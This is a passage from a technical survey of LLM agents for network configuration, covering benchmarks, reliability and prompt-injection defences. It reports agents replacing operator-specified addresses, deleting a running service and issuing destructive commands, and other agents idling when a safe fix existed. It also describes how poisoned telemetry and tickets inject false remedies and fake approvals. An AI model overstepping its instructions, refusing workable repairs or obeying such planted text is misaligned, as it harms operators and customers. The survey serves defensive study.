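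Thinking helped the other three models but hurt V4 Pro. The test accepts one action per turn, and with thinking on, V4 Pro sometimes wrote several at once. The test program returned an error, and the model then submitted the task without configuring anything. This happened in 7.9% of runs. Leaving those runs out would bring its pass rate to about 80%, still below the 85.2% without thinking, so these early submissions explain much of the drop but not all. A test program that ran the first action and ignored the rest might avoid this failure.

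Thinking raised V4 Flash's pass rate by almost 14 points, while its commands became slightly less similar to the reference solution, so judging the commands by that similarity would have been misleading.

Liu and colleagues read through failed runs and describe four kinds of failure, without counting how often each occurs:

- The agent lacks knowledge of a protocol or command. Asked to summarise routes in RIP, one agent used a workaround from other protocols, which also disturbed RIP settings that the task required.
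- The agent keeps checking and never gets on with the work. In one run it looked at the same routing sessions again and again and never set up all the connections.
- The agent gives up after an unexpected response, as V4 Pro did.
- The agent changes details that the task specified. One replaced the given 192.168.x addresses with a 10.x scheme of its own.

The clearest case of an agent not doing what the operator asked is the one that replaced the specified addresses with its own. The new scheme was consistent, so an engineer skimming the configuration might see nothing wrong, but the tests failed because they checked for the specified addresses. Ordinary code could block this error by comparing every address in a proposed command with those in the request. The same check would not catch the error of the agent that chose the wrong RIP command.

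### What the results leave out

The networks in *NetConfArena* are small, and the tasks do not include rollback or equipment from several manufacturers. The tests look for unwanted side effects only where the request explicitly forbids something, so an agent could pass every test and still leak routes to a neighbour if the request did not forbid it. The results include none of the leading closed models.

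Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in *NetAgentBench*, and it fully succeeded in 24% of 75 runs over five tasks. It succeeded in 60% of runs on a basic task with four routers, but only 13% on two tasks with the routing protocol OSPF and 17% on two with BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes with each other. This is much worse than DeepSeek's result, but the model is probably not the main reason. With only five tasks, one unusual task counts for a fifth of the total. All four models tested also stalled after meeting about a quarter of the required properties on the OSPF tasks, which may point to an obstacle in the setup. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since.

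Network size is a separate difficulty. *RoutingBench* (2026) tested agents on routing analysis in data-centre networks of up to 50,000 routers. The newer GPT-5.4 reached its limit at that size, meaning that at least a quarter of the tasks either did not fit into the model's input or took more than an hour. Configurations in such networks change roughly every hour, so a slower answer may be out of date.

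### False facts and where to get true ones

An agent can understand a request and still act on false information about telecoms. At a 2025 industry congress in Barcelona, the mobile operators' association GSMA invited about 40 people to trick TelecomGPT, a specialised model from Khalifa University. Bariah's *Building Trust in Telecom AI* describes 25 prompts that pushed the model to agree with false statements, for example that Wi-Fi 6 works at 3.5 GHz or that 5G signals cannot pass through glass. The model was more likely to agree with a false claim that contained real technical terms or sounded certain.

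Of the successful attacks, 20.5% concerned telecom history, 19.4% concerned radio frequencies, and 43.5% were a mixture of other plausible claims. Bariah calls phrases like "I'm your developer" powerful, but attacks that relied on such authority made up only 2.5% of the successes. These percentages are shares of the successful attacks, so they do not measure how often the model resisted. The participants were trying to fool the model, but an engineer who misremembers a frequency can make the same kind of false claim by accident, and a model that agrees will help configure the wrong frequency.

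Bariah recommends retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (Bekri, Abane and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval from fibre-network standards with formal checks of the design. Retrieval would probably have helped the agent that did not know the RIP command, if it had found the manual for the right software version. It cannot supply information that is not in any manual, such as which address range belongs to the finance department.

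An agent needs data about the particular network to do what the operator asked. Ericsson proposes storing the actual configurations in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, so that the model can look up which router serves which site. The system in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) uses a simpler table to translate a name such as "group x" into the router interface and address range it stands for. The table needs frequent updates, and an outdated entry is risky because the resulting rule will look as precise as a correct one.

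A model can misread correct data. The small models that Ahmed and colleagues tested had a current snapshot of all six machines in their input. One request was for the machine with the lowest memory use, which was 34.27%. A model found the right machine but gave the machine's storage use, 18%, instead. The best two model families had accuracy scores of 0.92 to nearly 1 on requirements stated in the request, but only 0.69 to 0.74 when they had to look up the value. A few lines of ordinary code can find the lowest number in a column, so an agent should leave that step to a tool.

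### Writing the goal as mathematics

Operators can also have the LLM write the goal as an optimisation problem, which states a quantity to minimise or maximise and the limits that any solution must respect. An ordinary program called a solver then finds the best solution, so the LLM no longer chooses the settings. Engineers can inspect the problem before anything runs.

A one-sentence request rarely contains enough information for an agent to weigh the operator's goals against each other. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (2026) distinguishes goals for running an area of the network, such as saving energy, from goals for a connection, such as low delay. A request like "save energy tonight, but look after video calls" contains both. Suppose plan A uses 8 kW and gives video calls a delay of 40 milliseconds, while plan B uses 5 kW with a delay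 of 70 milliseconds. The agent can't tell from the request which plan the operator would prefer.

One translation minimises power as long as the delay stays below 50 milliseconds, which leaves only plan A. Another adds the two aims together, as in

*cost = power in kW + delay in milliseconds / 20*

Plan A's total is then 8 + 2 = 10 and plan B's is 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, so the solver picks B. Each answer is the best one for its formula. The operator never mentioned 50 milliseconds or a division by 20, so the LLM must have supplied one of them. *OmniPlan* (2026) takes an approach like the second, using an LLM to turn a planning request into a list of preferences over aims such as power, throughput and delay. Showing the operator both plans and asking which one they want would settle which formula to use faster than asking them to approve a formula.

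Solvers also do not detect errors in the problems they are given. *Agentic Wireless Optimization* (2026) warns that an LLM may leave out a power limit or mix up decibels and ordinary units, and the solver may still return a solution that satisfies the problem as written. A transmit power of 30 dBm is one watt, so a program that reads it as 30 watts is wrong by a factor of 30. The paper suggests checks based on physics and simulation, which should catch an error of that size. They are less likely to catch a limit that is physically reasonable but not the one the operator wanted.

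An LLM can mistranslate a request and still produce the correct result. *SemOPT* (2026), which is about optimisation in general, describes a problem that required investing a total of 200,000 yuan. The LLM-based system wrote "at most 200,000" instead. The best solution happened to use all the money, so the answer was still right and the usual benchmark would have marked it correct. With different prices, the best solution might have used less, and the two versions would have given different answers. Before trusting a translation, engineers can check for such errors by solving it several times with different numbers, including some for which the likely misreadings would change the result.

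## Whether it acts consistently and safely over many steps

An agent can understand a request correctly and still cause an outage while carrying it out. Most changes take several commands, and the network keeps carrying customers' traffic while the agent runs them. An operator needs to know whether the network ends up as requested, whether anything breaks during the change, and whether the agent would do the same thing if given the same request again. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

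### Right at the end, wrong on the way

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, define correctness and safety separately. They treat a task as a series of network states, where *s*₀ is the state at the start and *s*ₜ is the state after the agent's action number *t*. For a run of *n* actions, with a target state *g* and a set of constraints *C*:

*Correct = 1 if sₙ ≡ g, and 0 otherwise*

*Safe = 1 if sₜ satisfies C for every t from 1 to n, and 0 otherwise*

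The sign ≡ means "equivalent for this task". In a routing repair, for example, the final state can count as equivalent to the target if every computer can reach every other. Correctness depends only on the final state, but a single bad state at any point makes the run unsafe.

Suppose a router connects offices A, B and C, and somebody has switched off the port to C. Offices that could communicate at the start must stay connected. The agent wrongly suspects the port to B.

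| Step | Action | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | Switch off the port to B | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Switch on the port to C | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | Switch the port to B back on | Works | Works | Works |

This run is correct but unsafe, because A and B lose their connection after step 1 and get it back only at step 3. The gap may last a few seconds, or much longer if the agent's program crashes before step 3.

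Something similar happened in Liu and colleagues' test on the ring of four routers. The agent first tried to hide an address range from Eason but hid it from Aria instead. Aria had no route to the range from turn 5 until the agent removed the block in turn 10, and the agent spent 30 seconds of that time waiting for the routers to settle. The run passed every test because the tests covered only the final state of the network.

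Some commands do harm only when they run a second time. Automation tools often re-apply a configuration to undo unplanned changes, and Twabi and colleagues describe how this can go wrong with OSPF, a routing protocol in which routers regularly send each other hello messages. In their example, the commands first stop these messages on every port and then restart them on one. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working router it briefly interrupts the messages, and the neighbouring router may drop the connection. Their benchmark, NetAgentBench, runs an agent's commands twice but checks the network after the second run finishes. It would probably miss this dropout, since the routers should have reconnected by then.

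Bilal and colleagues call deploying a new configuration without temporary disruption the real challenge, and finding the configuration only one part of the problem.

Repairing faults and avoiding new ones are different skills, even when a test compares only the network's state at the start and the end. In the repair benchmark by Protogeros et al., GPT-5.2 fully fixed 25.5% of the networks and Claude 4.5 Opus 24.3%. Requirements that the model newly broke made up 8.6% of all broken requirements, old and new, for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B had an even lower share, 2.0%, but it repaired almost nothing. An agent that never changed the network would get a perfect safety score, so that score means little without the correctness score.

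### NetArena and the value of thousands of tasks

Zhou and colleagues published NetArena in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Two earlier benchmarks for similar work had only 33 and 48 tasks, which experts had written by hand. NetArena generates its own. For a repair task, a program builds a healthy network, injects faults and gives the agent the broken version. For a planning task, it picks a series of changes and works out the state they should lead to. There are three kinds of task:

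- In capacity planning, the agent writes code to answer questions about a model of a data centre with 5,493 components, or to add and remove equipment.
- In routing, the agent repairs an emulated router that joins two to four small networks, using one command at a time.
- In service policy, the agent repairs the rules that determine which of the 11 programs behind a demonstration online shop may communicate.

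The five agents in the study used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. They solved 24% of the tasks on average, and the best agent solved less than 60%. The ways they failed may be more relevant today than their scores. In the online shop, GPT-4o agents were often too aggressive, and one agent deleted a running program, which immediately interrupted the service. Other agents were so cautious that they did nothing when a safe repair existed.

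NetArena's more lasting contribution is statistical. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *N* tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is

*p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)*

If one agent succeeds on 40% of 100 tasks and another on 50%, their confidence intervals run from about 30% to 50% and from 40% to 60%, so the difference could be luck. With 5,000 tasks each, the intervals shrink to about 39–41% and 49–51%. In NetArena, larger task sets reduced the overlap between agents' intervals from as much as 85% to zero. After 150 tasks in the online shop, a GPT-4o agent and a Qwen agent looked about equally correct and equally safe, but after 2,000 the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe.

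Adding more tasks reduces only random error. Every routing task had one router and faults from the same five families, so the result is a precise measurement of a narrow skill. The safety score also doesn't fully match its definition. In the routing tasks, an agent loses safety points for a harmless change that doesn't fix the fault. In capacity planning, the safety check runs once, after the agent's code has finished, so there are no intermediate states to check.

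### The same task again

Testing an agent on many different tasks gives a good measure of its average performance, but an operator also needs to know whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again. NetAgentBench, which Twabi and colleagues published in April 2026, rebuilds an identical network for every run, so any difference between runs should come from the agent. Their paper mentions 25 repetitions of each task, but its totals and percentages fit 15. If 15 is correct, GPT-5 succeeded in 9 of its 15 attempts at the easiest task. Someone who tested it once would probably have concluded that it could do the task.

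*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures consistency with pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If each run has a 60% chance of success, five runs all succeed about 8% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues use (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. It equals 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half succeed. GPT-5's 9 successes in 15 runs give 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, which is reasonable for a measure of consistency but makes the score a poor basis for choosing an agent.

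Twabi and colleagues also counted "meltdowns", in which an agent stops responding sensibly to bad news. A run counts as a meltdown if the agent shows any of these signs:

- It repeats the same command at least four times in a row.
- It issues three or more destructive commands within five.
- It spends more than 25 turns with almost nothing achieved.
- It takes ten diagnostic steps in a row.
- It submits work with a score below 0.30.

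| Model | Fully successful runs | Runs with a meltdown | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

The most successful model also melted down most often. Llama-3.3 had the lowest meltdown rate, mainly because it gave up after three or four turns, before a loop could develop. Some signs of a meltdown are more serious for an operator than others. Ten diagnostic steps in a row waste time without changing the network, but a burst of destructive commands can take customers offline. Such bursts drove GPT-5's high rate, so a limit on destructive commands might have prevented much of the harm.

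Neither NetArena nor NetAgentBench tested the leading models of late 2026, and the newest repeated-run results come from outside networking. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their customer-service and general-assistant tasks five times, with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and two years of new models had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order may not matter when looking up a customer's booking, but an agent that upgrades a router before moving the traffic off it, rather than after, causes an outage.

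*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on each of 87 general tasks. Sonnet succeeded every time on 12 tasks, only sometimes on another 12, and never on the other 63. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, the share with unstable results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. Measurements of consistency can also be unstable. Based on the larger set, Sonnet should have had unstable results on about 13 of the 50 tasks if they were a random selection, but it had them on 23.

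### Why one prompt can give different answers

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary code picks one. The code usually samples, meaning it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs can differ by design. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the code always pick the most likely token.

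Even then, the output can change from run to run because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common for LLMs. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027.

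The order of addition depends partly on other people's requests. To save time, servers process several users' prompts together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can give slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. The difference matters when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The two answers were identical up to that word, but the text after it followed from different words. A change like this could affect which router a network agent inspects first.

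Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. On the other tests, the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 2 points. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers. The models tested were small and date from 2025 or earlier, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the same effect in production systems and code generation.

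Operators who run their own models can largely prevent identical requests from producing different outputs. They can compute with 32-bit numbers, which is slower and uses more memory, or use special chip code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic LLMs but describes systems that use such code to produce identical outputs every time. Customers of a cloud model depend on the provider for this consistency. OpenAI, for instance, warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time.

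Repeatable output makes it much easier to reproduce a failure and find its cause, though a deterministic model can also make the same mistake every time. Repeatability helps less with an agent's consistency on a live network, because the agent almost never gets the same input twice. A new timestamp in a log or two alarms in a different order will change the prompt, and may change the model's response. Rewording a prompt can have the same effect, and in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most of the recent leading models handled rewording only modestly better than older ones.

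Long inputs are another difficulty. The networks in the benchmark by Protogeros et al. had about 16,100 lines of configuration on average, and the injected faults affected only about 50 of them. Shortening the input did not reliably help. The best models did better with all the files than with only the faulty ones, presumably because the healthy files show how the network should work. When models chose which files to read, GPT-5 mini found 82.6% of the faulty ones and its repair score rose by 5.7 points, while Gemini 3 Flash found only 68.1% and its score fell by 4.7 points.

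An agent's input grows with every tool result, so a step late in a long run is probably harder than the same step early on. Liu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this with Qwen3-32B. When the model reasoned at length before acting, the share of turns without a recognisable action rose from 0.5% to 13%. They suggest that the longer text made the model less likely to keep to the required format.

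### From one task to a thousand changes

Small failure rates compound quickly over many tasks. If an agent succeeds on each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, it succeeds on all *n* tasks with probability *pⁿ*. The first row of the table sets *p* to 85.2%, the best pass rate Liu and colleagues measured.

| Success rate per task | All of 10 tasks succeed | All of 100 tasks succeed | Expected failures in 1,000 tasks |
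|---|---|---|---|
| 85.2% | 20% | Practically never | 148 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.1 |

An operator that makes a thousand changes a day with a 99.9% reliable agent should expect one failure a day on average. About 37% of days would have none. For 99% of days to pass without a failure, the agent would need to succeed on about 99.999% of changes.

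The expected number of failures is correct even if the tasks are not independent, but the chance of a day without failures is not. If the thousand changes are the same filter update on a thousand routers, they may all succeed or all fail, depending on whether the agent interprets the update correctly. An average of one failure a day could then mean 999 days without failures, followed by one on which every router gets a bad filter. Most operators would much prefer one small failure every day, which an engineer can fix quickly.

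Sonnet succeeded in all five runs on 12 tasks, or 13.8% of the total. If every run had independently had Sonnet's overall success rate of 19.3%, only about 0.03% of tasks would have succeeded five times in a row. The actual share was higher because some tasks were easy for the model and most were beyond it. Repeated tests can therefore help an operator identify the tasks that an agent handles reliably. The 12 tasks are candidates, but five successes are weak evidence, since an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed five times in a row 59% of the time.

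Feedback improves the odds when something notices the failure. Suppose an outside check catches 90% of failed tasks, the operator undoes them, and the agent tries once more with the same 85.2% chance. The success rate per task becomes

*0.852 + 0.148 × 0.9 × 0.852 = 0.965*

and the chance that ten tasks all succeed rises from 20% to about 70%. But an agent that failed because it misunderstood a command may well fail again for the same reason. If the second attempt works only 40% of the time, the chance for ten tasks is 37%. Retries also can't help with failures that the check misses. Even with unlimited attempts at the original 85.2%, the chance for ten tasks would stop at about 84%.

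The 85.2% already includes the agent's own testing and corrections, so further gains from feedback would have to come from more turns or from a check outside the agent. The simplest outside check is to undo every run that ends without a submission and give the task to an engineer. Only the 3.3% of runs with wrong submissions would then go undetected, so a series of ten tasks would have no wrong submissions about 71% of the time. But engineers would get nearly a quarter of the tasks, including some that the agent had completed.

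Retries are riskier on a live network than in an emulator, because every attempt makes another series of changes that can break something along the way. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being safe, a run of 20 actions has about an 82% chance of breaking nothing, and two such runs have about a 67% chance. An operator avoids this added risk only if the failed attempts happen outside the live network.

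## Instructions hidden in tickets, logs and telemetry

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but an agent on a live network also reads text from strangers, who may want a filter removed or a break-in overlooked. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attacker leaves the text where the agent will read it, such as in a ticket or a log. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect kind as a mismatch of authority, because the text changes what the agent does even though its source has no right to direct the agent. The attacker may never contact the agent, because the agent reads the text while doing an ordinary job for an honest operator.

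### Why an LLM cannot fully separate instructions from data

Ericsson explains that the input to an LLM has three parts: standing instructions from whoever built or deployed the system, the user's request, and the data to work on. The model receives all three as one stream of text, so any labels developers put around the data are also just text.

Databases have a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the query separately from the field's contents, so the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix. An LLM predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Training can make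 a model favour the developer's instructions, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an attacker can get them to use permissions the attacker lacks.

Older machine-learning models are vulnerable to a related attack that uses slightly altered inputs, known as adversarial examples. The attacker usually has to study the model or query it many times to find an alteration that changes the output. The model's possible outputs also limit the damage. False signal measurements could make the antenna controller tilt the antenna the wrong way, but only within the angles that engineers allow.

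An injection into an agent can be a sentence in plain English, and the agent may respond by using any tool it has. Invariance tests help less against such injections, because a ticket containing a false statement may look exactly like a normal one.

### Which records outsiders can influence

Many security logs contain text that an attacker chose. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists several fields that can carry such text, including requested web addresses, domain names looked up and usernames entered at login. A server may record all of these automatically, so even a failed login can add an attacker's text to a log that an agent reads.

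| Record | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| Web, firewall and login logs | Anyone who can send the network a request |
| Tickets and chat messages | Customers and staff, or someone using their accounts |
| Written procedures and internal help pages | Staff who can edit them, or whoever wrote the text they copied |
| Manufacturers' notices | The manufacturer, or someone posing as it |
| Traffic counters | Anyone who sends traffic, though they can change only the numbers |
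| Approval records for changes | Only the people who approve changes, if the operator protects the system |

Outsiders can sometimes also influence when the agent reads these records. For example, a burst of failed requests may raise an alert that starts the agent.

### False explanations in telemetry

The strongest evidence that this works comes from *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025). AIOps means using AI to run IT systems, and network suppliers such as Cisco already offer AIOps assistants (Schneier on Security, *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, 2025). The attacker in the study had no account or inside knowledge. They sent requests that caused errors, and the system recorded part of each request in its telemetry. The recorded text gave a false explanation of the errors and a harmful remedy, such as going back to a software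 version with a known security flaw.

The team tested three demonstration web applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's remedy in about 90% of the 180 trials. GPT-4.1 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o, but still failed in 84% of its trials.

Ordinary prompt injections, which tell the model to drop its task, never worked in the same setup, and the agent often identified them as attacks. False remedies are harder to recognise because the agent is supposed to be looking for a remedy. They also got past three dedicated injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

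The 90% figure is probably too high for a real incident. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had no true cause to find, and a trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the remedy, even if it was never carried out. However, agents often added correct details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who checked those details would find them accurate and might approve the remedy.

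Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes outsiders' text from telemetry. Before the agent goes live, a program sends a marker word to every input of the application and searches the telemetry for it. This reveals which fields outsiders can write to. When the agent reads a log, ordinary code replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the log still shows, for example, that one user caused forty errors.

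The defence stopped every attack when the team repeated the trials, and it had little effect on the agent's normal work. It could still fail if the setup missed a field, or if a log had no regular structure for the code to recognise. It would not suit tickets, because the agent needs to read what the user wrote.

### Summaries are easier to distort than verdicts

An agent with no tools can still mislead the people who rely on it. Pandey and Bhujang added injections to attack records and had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested every combination of four injection types, four defence levels and the three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions with 120 malicious records in each.

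Blunt orders never changed a classification, but false claims of authority made the undefended model label 68% of the attacks harmless. Summaries were more vulnerable, and text that imitated the system's own formatting distorted 96% of them, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. Almost none of the distorted summaries explicitly called the record harmless, so a monitor that looked only for that verdict would have missed nearly all of them.

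The average success rate of injections fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the strongest defence, which limited the model to a few fixed answers. However, these averages include types of injection that almost never worked, and a real attacker would choose one that works. Against the strongest defence, the most effective injection still succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

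### Seven ways to run a network agent

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compares defences specifically on network operations. In each of its 130 scenarios, the model receives an operator's task and a record, such as a ticket, an alert or a log, and then proposes one call to one of six mock tools. Three tools look up measurements, logs or written procedures, and a fourth opens an incident ticket. The other two are riskier because one reveals the network's internal layout and the other changes its configuration.

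Forty scenarios contain no attack, 40 contain an obvious malicious instruction, and 40 contain a more plausible one, such as a false approval or emergency. In the last 10, trusted records show that somebody really has approved the change. The team tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so the 80 attack scenarios gave 240 attack instances. An action counted as unsafe if it applied an unapproved change or revealed the network's layout when it shouldn't have.

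| Defence | How it works | Unsafe, obvious attacks | Unsafe, plausible attacks | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs whatever the model proposes | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions | The prompt warns that records are untrusted | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Reminder | Repeats the warning after the record | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Marked data | Puts markers around the record | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
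| LLM judge | The same model reviews the proposal without seeing the record | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Blanket block | Code refuses every configuration change | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Policy gate | Code checks the proposal against trusted records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defences that depend on an LLM worked much better with some models than others. With marked data, Llama took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks and Qwen in 48.75%. Qwen also accounted for 23 of the judge's 24 failures. An operator who tested such a defence on Llama and then switched to Qwen would lose most of the protection.

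The blanket block covered only configuration changes, so it did not stop 12 unsafe actions, all of which revealed the network's layout. It also stopped every approved change, while the policy gate let them all through. The team did not test the reminder, the marked data or the judge on approved changes, so these defences may also have stopped some legitimate work.

### One request at the policy gate

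A policy gate is non-LLM code that allows or blocks a proposed action by checking trusted records. Suppose an operator asks an agent why router B2 is dropping packets, and somebody has falsely written in the ticket that a manager approved a new filter for B2.

1. The model reads the ticket and proposes a call to the configuration tool, naming B2 and the new filter.
2. The gate checks that the tool exists and that the call includes all the necessary details.
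3. The gate looks up the change in the operator's change-management system. It never reads the ticket, so the note has no effect on it.
4. The system has no approval for this change, so the gate blocks the call.
5. The gate runs a safe action instead, usually fetching the logs.

For a genuine change, the record must show an approval, an open maintenance window (the period when engineers may make the change) and a change-request number. The tool, device and exact configuration must also match the record. If a manager had approved the filter for router B3, the gate would still block it on B2.

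Shayoni and colleagues tested this logic separately with ten approved changes. The gate allowed all ten when the records were correct. It blocked all 90 variants with one or two errors, such as the wrong device or an expired window.

### What 0 out of 240 means

Zero failures in a test do not prove that the failure rate is zero. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that the team used is

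*1.96² / (n + 1.96²)*

which gives 1.58% for 240 trials. But the 240 trials reuse 80 scenarios with three models, so they are not independent. With *n* = 80, the limit would be about 4.6%.

Neither figure is very informative about this gate, however, because the gate requires a matching record and none of the attacks had one. Only a bug could have let an attack through, so a million more attacks of the same kind should also fail. The main uncertainty is about situations that the benchmark does not contain.

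The benchmark stops after one tool call, so it does not test tasks with several steps, in which a real agent goes on to read the result. The gate's usual safe action is to fetch logs, and outsiders can write to many of them. The gate would check any change the agent proposed next, but text planted in the logs might already have led the agent to a false diagnosis.

The gate also depends on the records being genuine and up to date. If an attacker can edit the change-management system, a forged approval looks the same as a real one. Even a genuine record shows only that someone approved a change, so a gate would have allowed the filter deletion at Rogers if the record had listed it.

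Some of the benchmark's other results also slightly overstate how well the gate works. The agent did something useful in 99% of attack scenarios with the gate and 17% without it, but much of that difference comes from the code that fetches logs after a block. Models often wrote device names or times in the wrong format, and the test program corrected them before scoring. On a live network, a gate that compares names exactly would probably block many legitimate changes unless the operator added similar corrections. The ten approved cases all involve configuration changes, so they do not test whether the gate allows legitimate requests for the network's layout.

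### Larger models

The three models in NetInjectBench have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are at least two years old. Much larger models resist injections far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

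The success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how persistent the attacker is. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for the older Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

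An attacker can easily keep trying on a network, because every failed request can leave another line in a log. If each of the 15 attempts on Opus 5 had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.13%, and 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about three quarters of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because by the same reasoning 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 should practically always have succeeded at least once. They didn't, so attacks must be much harder on some tasks than on others.

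Attackers are also working on new methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found web pages with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. None of these attacks involved network operations, so they don't show how often a leading model would accept a false approval in a fault ticket. A low rate of successful attacks in a browser test is encouraging, but the false remedies in telemetry succeeded against models that ignored ordinary injections.

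### Input filters and closed lists of actions

An operator can also screen text before the agent reads it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter in a system that responds to security alerts. A separate LLM call checks whether a log only describes an attack or also contains instructions. The filter raised the share of 200 malicious inputs recognised from 25% with the unprotected model to 94.5%, and it wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

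These numbers may not apply to network agents. The team took the malicious inputs from public collections of harmful requests, put them inside realistic logs and sometimes disguised them. A plausible but false remedy is less obviously harmful than those requests. Filters that search for known phrases are even weaker because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

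The filter and a second check on the model's answer raised the typical response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. That is acceptable for a ticket but much too slow for the faster closed loops in the RAN. Putting a small, fast model in front reduced the delay to 0.2 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the malicious inputs.

The same system also limits what the agent can do if an injection gets past the filter. The model can only choose an action from a fixed list, such as blocking an IP address, stopping a program or disabling a user account, and name a target. Ordinary code checks that the target has the right form and inserts it into a command that engineers wrote beforehand. An attacker might still influence which action and target the model chooses, but cannot create a new command.

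In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the attacker's address. Four would have blocked an address when the expected response was to disable a user account. One was meant to stop a program but named the wrong target, and the code would have rejected that target because it had the wrong form. None of the 41 actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to wait for human approval, so this result is only weak evidence about the design.

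The closed list allowed the four address blocks, and the code could not detect that another action would have been better. On a telecom network, blocking a valid address could cut off a large customer. A closed list is still useful in emergencies, when nobody has had time to create the approval record that a policy gate needs. An operator could allow an agent to block one address for ten minutes without a record, and require a record for everything else.

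### Limiting the harm

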